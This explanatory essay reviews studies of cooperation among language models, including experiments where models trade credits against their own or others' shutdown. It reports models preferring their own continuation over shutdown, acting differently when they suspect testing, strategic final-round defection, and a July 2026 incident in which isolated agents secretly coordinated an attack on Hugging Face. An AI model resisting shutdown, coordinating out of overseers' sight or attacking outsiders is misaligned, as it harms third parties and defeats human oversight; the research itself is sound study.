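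Perrault and Wilder described the other model in seven ways. In two of them, they called it the chooser's own "continuation" or a "fork" of it, and told the chooser that it had the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and the same memory of the conversation. Only the word differed, so a model that treats a continuation better than a fork can't be doing so because it expects more in return. The other model could also be the same model with a different history, or a different model, which some versions described as having similar goals or similar capabilities. The last was a model from an unknown family that had spent most of its spare resources playing video games.

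There were also three settings. In the baseline, the other model would never learn what the chooser decided. In the public setting, future partners could see the chooser's decisions. In the "repeated evaluation" setting, the prompt said that this was a simulated evaluation used in training, and that the chooser's reward was its credits averaged over many runs.

A superrational model would be generous to its own copies under repeated evaluation, because copies that each give 40 credits to another copy earn more than copies that each take 20 for themselves.

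### What the three models did

In the baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol valued the credits of a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued other models' credits less. It often accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for any other model, including a fork. It was also quite willing to let its continuation shut down in return for 100 credits. It behaved as though only the combined credits of itself and its continuation mattered.

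Perrault and Wilder take the difference between a continuation and a fork as evidence that some of Sol's generosity doesn't depend on a return. Its generosity with credits towards a model with similar goals is weaker evidence, because two agents that both want more paperclips in the world, whoever makes them, would each value the other's credits as much as its own without caring about the other. But shared goals don't explain why Sol nearly always refused to accept shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a model that would spend them in the same way. An agent that cared only about its goals should have accepted, unless it expected to earn more than that by surviving.

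When its choices were public, Sol gave other models more credits and more of the tasks it preferred. This suggests it was responding to the chance that future partners would find out. Publicity didn't make it more willing to accept its own shutdown or less willing to accept theirs. Under repeated evaluation it became much less generous, even to copies, although it still gave some weight to the credits of its continuation and of models with similar goals. It didn't appear to reason that its copies would choose as it did.

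The open-weight model GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It gave more credits and better tasks to unfamiliar models when its choices were public, and less to everyone under repeated evaluation. It was also somewhat reluctant to let any other model shut down. This hardly changed when its choices became public, so concern for its reputation probably wasn't the reason.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was different. In the baseline it valued nearly every other model's credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown so that others could continue, and refused to let others shut down for its benefit. Publicity made little difference. Perrault and Wilder conclude that most of its cooperation didn't depend on getting something in return. Under repeated evaluation, Fable valued the credits of its continuation or fork more than those of other models, and became more willing to let its copies shut down in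 exchange for credits. Neither of the other models did this, which is roughly what a model would do if it wanted to raise the total earned by all its copies.

The baseline resembles the situation that worries sceptics, because the other model can't repay, punish or even find out. Fable still helped it, and for most kinds of partner, Sol more often than not gave up 100 credits to keep the partner running. These results count against the idea that any capable agent will ignore a party that has no leverage over it. But the credits were imaginary, and nothing the models did affected their real prospects.

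The experiment is weaker evidence about agents with different goals. The video-game player was the only partner whose goals clearly differed from the chooser's. It was also the main exception to Fable's generosity, since Fable was more willing to let it shut down. So even the most generous model responded to what its partner would do with the resources. But playing video games doesn't conflict with anything Fable wants, apart from using up credits. None of the partners wanted something that would have set back the chooser's goals.

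### How much weight the answers can bear

Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have stable dispositions in this area, and that presenting the task differently can change their behaviour dramatically. They offer their results mainly as a demonstration of methods for studying later models, which they expect to have more stable dispositions because developers will want consistent agents. Some estimates also rest on little data. In one condition, Fable answered only five of 48 requests and refused the rest.

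Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Perrault and Wilder searched samples of the models' reasoning and stated reasons for any mention that the situation might be a test or simulation. GLM 5.3 mentioned this in 19% of baseline responses, and Fable in 4%. Even when the models were told in the prompt that they were being evaluated, GLM mentioned it in only 46% of responses and Fable in 29%. Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 responses across all settings. A model can evidently recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are minimums for how often the models did so.

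A model's stated reasons don't reliably show what changed its behaviour. When GLM became more generous in public, most of the change came from responses that mentioned reputation or reciprocity, but Sol's behaviour sometimes shifted with almost no sign of it in the reasoning summaries OpenAI provides. Perrault and Wilder therefore rely on models' choices rather than their explanations.

### Whether reasoning makes models more selfish

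Many recent models, called *reasoning models*, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that these models cooperated less than others, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence makes agents cooperative. The paper used a *public goods game*, which is like a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each of four players can keep its points or put them in a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally among all four. If each starts with 100 points and all contribute, each ends up with 200. A player who keeps its points while the other three contribute ends up with 250.

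| Model family | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

These figures come from a single round, in which a player who wants only points should keep them. The reasoning models may have recognized this more often. But Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, and all-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, while all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, although groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had little information to help it work out that contributing might earn it more points.

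GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the problem in steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence that reasoning itself can matter. However, GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one example they included making sure that it protected its own interests, so the steps may have influenced its goals as well as helped it think.

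*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different public goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds, and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one where they couldn't. Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

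But their own results for another reasoning model, o3-mini, show the opposite pattern. It contributed 9.3 tokens with low reasoning effort, 11.1 with medium and 12.6 with high. The last figure comes from a single run, so the increase isn't certain, but there is no sign that more reasoning made the model contribute less.

A larger comparison also does not show a consistent effect of extended reasoning on cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. Across generations, the cooperation rate for OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3%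 to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Affonso's main comparison is between the cooperation rates of GPT-5 Nano (1.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%), but the two models faced different opponents. The more expensive models, including Opus, played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, once for each combination, while the cheaper ones also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do, so the opponents could explain part of the gap. The totals also need checking, because the two parts of the study should add up to about 57,900 trials, but Affonso reports 51,906. The opposite trends at OpenAI and Google are more reliable, since they mostly compare cheaper models that played the same opponents.

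*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models nearly always defect in one-off games, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues had told the models to maximise their own points, so the models that defected were following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal, which left each model to decide for itself what to aim for.

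A group can also do badly because its members are incompetent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, and terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" appeared 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld anything on purpose, but it did poorly because it handled the task badly.

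There is decent evidence that reasoning made several models from 2024 and early 2025 less cooperative in one-off games, but little evidence that it does so in general. Cooperation seems to depend more on which company made the model and whether the prompt tells it to maximise points. This fits Bostrom's view that an agent's skill at reasoning doesn't determine its goals.

### The last round

A model that cooperates only to get something in return should stop cooperating in the last round if it knows which round is last. Affonso told models that they would play ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last. People in similar experiments usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

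Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and points out that they still mentioned fairness in their reasoning in the last round. But a model that plays tit for tat without thinking about the ending would also cooperate in the last round if its partner had cooperated in the round before. Opus 4.6 played much like tit for tat, cooperating 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. Affonso accepts that the models may not have applied backward induction.

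Gemini 3 Pro's record is easier to interpret. Its first nine rounds alone could have made it look like a dependable partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that some recent reasoning models keep cooperating to the end of a game, while others consistently defect in the last round.

### Reputation, contracts and messages

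Tewolde and colleagues tested which arrangements would make cooperation worthwhile for models trying to maximise their own points. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with one arrangement added at a time. In theory, nearly all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result after a simulated selection process in which higher-scoring models became more common.

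| Arrangement | Gain achieved | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with records of partners and their earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| New partners each round, with records of partners only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| A contract that moves points between players | 80% | 100% |

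Contracts work here much as they did in the warehouse game, by making a lone defector pay enough that it no longer benefits from defecting. The models wrote and voted on the contracts themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case.

This supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that enforceable contracts can produce cooperation between agents that care only about themselves. But the researchers enforced every contract perfectly, so the models never had a chance to evade payment. None of the models was strong enough to ignore the court, either.

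Selection increased cooperation when one of these arrangements was in place and reduced it when there was none. This also helps explain why, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), large groups of agents tend towards poor collective outcomes when they copy whoever has been most successful. Without contracts or something similar, free-riding often benefits the individual agent, so it spreads when others copy success.

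Reputation had a surprisingly weak effect in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although an agent protecting its reputation should cooperate less in that case.

Other studies found that models do respond to reputation. de Melo and colleagues told Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o that a questionnaire had shown their partner to be cooperative or competitive. Over 20 rounds against scripted partners, the models cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% of the time with those described as competitive. Newer reasoning models also relied on reputation.

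These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, reputation was a simple label indicating how a model's partner was likely to behave. Tewolde and colleagues' models had to interpret a record of earlier moves, and would have gained by considering how their own record would look to future partners. Perrault and Wilder tested more directly whether models take their own reputation into account. They told three models that their choices would be public, and two became more generous.

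Changing partners doesn't always make language models cooperate less. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it understands the incentives.

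Results on communication also conflict. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages raised cooperation among four different models from 0% to 96.7% in a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunting the stag is best for each player as long as the others join in. Nobody gains by lying about joining, so the others can believe the message. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a player who intends to defect has a reason to promise cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that messages in ordinary language reduced cooperation in that game for one model, Mistral Large.

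The same study found that repeating a game doesn't consistently increase cooperation, which seems to contradict Tewolde and colleagues. But it measured cooperation in the final round, when repetition gives players the least reason to cooperate.

Models can also respond to a partner's facial expressions, even though a scripted partner can show any expression regardless of what it will do next. de Melo and colleagues showed models a picture of their partner's face after each round. The models cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners that looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, and 43.6% of the time with partners that showed the opposite.

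Punishment may not work among models as it does among people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models in a public goods game. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on, but only one of the models did. When models could pay to punish each other, contributions fell most among those that spent the most on punishment. Punishment may have driven contributions down, or falling contributions may have provoked more punishment. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, all the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite.

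### Learning from varied partners

The models in these experiments already had whatever habits their training had given them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead trained small networks from scratch to maximise their own scores in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. These agents had no instructions or human writing to learn kindness from, so any cooperation had to come from each agent pursuing its own reward.

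Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves. Agents trained this way ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers left out the fixed strategies, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents ended up defecting.

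Weis and colleagues traced how this happened:

1. Agents that met many different strategies learned to identify an opponent during a game and adapt to it.
2. The researchers froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, much as Press and Dyson's strategies do.
3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each agent's attempts to push the other towards cooperation worked, and both became more cooperative.

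This is good evidence that self-interested agents can learn to reciprocate without anyone designing them to. It is much less encouraging for weaker agents, because the frozen agent could adapt within a game but never learn to resist extortion, and its opponent took the larger share. Agents cooperated only when each could put pressure on the other. We don't know whether the result would hold for large language models or for games with more than two choices.

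### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity evaluation began to communicate, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Perrault and Wilder write in their discussion of the investigation that some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of completing the task to help the group.

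The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without anyone asking them to, and that outsiders may suffer when they do. It provides little evidence about agents with different goals, because these agents were largely copies of each other and were working on similar tasks. Perrault and Wilder point out that the public evidence doesn't show why the agents cooperated. Training may have led them to value the success of whatever group they belonged to. Each may have wanted an outcome that another copy could achieve equally well. As near-copies, they may also have found it easier to guess what the others would do, such as where they would leave messages.

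These explanations predict different behaviour when the copies' rewards conflict. An agent that values its group should keep helping the other copies, but one that helps because they share its goal should stop.

### What an informative test would need

To test whether agents with different goals would cooperate, researchers first need agents that have goals. In most of these experiments, the only goal is a score described in the prompt, which a model may treat as part of a role. Perrault and Wilder suggest training models to want something specific, such as a fictitious currency, although they say it is still unknown whether training or prompting gives more realistic results. Researchers could train one model to want paperclips and another to want stamps, then have them compete for the same electricity.

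They would also need to vary whether the partner has the same goal independently of whether it can repay or retaliate. The table shows what a model would do if it had only one reason to help.

| Only reason to help | Different goal, can repay | Same goal, cannot repay | Different goal, cannot repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a return | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Wants the shared goal achieved | Doesn't help | Helps | Doesn't help |
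| Cares about the partner | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The last column is closest to the position of humans who have lost their leverage. To test whether a model keeps cooperating with a partner it no longer needs, researchers could give the partner something the model needs and remove it halfway through, without the model knowing in advance when this would happen. The model should also have a real chance to take what the partner owns, since a test that only lets it help or not help would give little evidence about whether it would do so.

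A test of cooperation shouldn't use a game that looks like a famous one, because a model may follow the usual advice for that game instead of responding to the actual payoffs. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that the usual advice to cooperate no longer applied. GPT-4o defected 70% of the time when it answered directly but 35% when it reasoned first, apparently because it identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma while reasoning and followed the standard advice. Without reasoning, Mistral-Nemo never defected under either set of payoffs. This problem may be shrinking, since de Melo and colleagues found that newer reasoning models nearly always cooperate in a game where cooperation is plainly best for everyone, while older models did less well on this check.

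It is harder to keep a model from recognizing the test itself. Even if its partner in an experiment is powerless, the researchers can retrain the model or decline to release it. A model that suspects they are watching can't count on its choice staying secret, and it may spare a powerless partner to protect its reputation with them.
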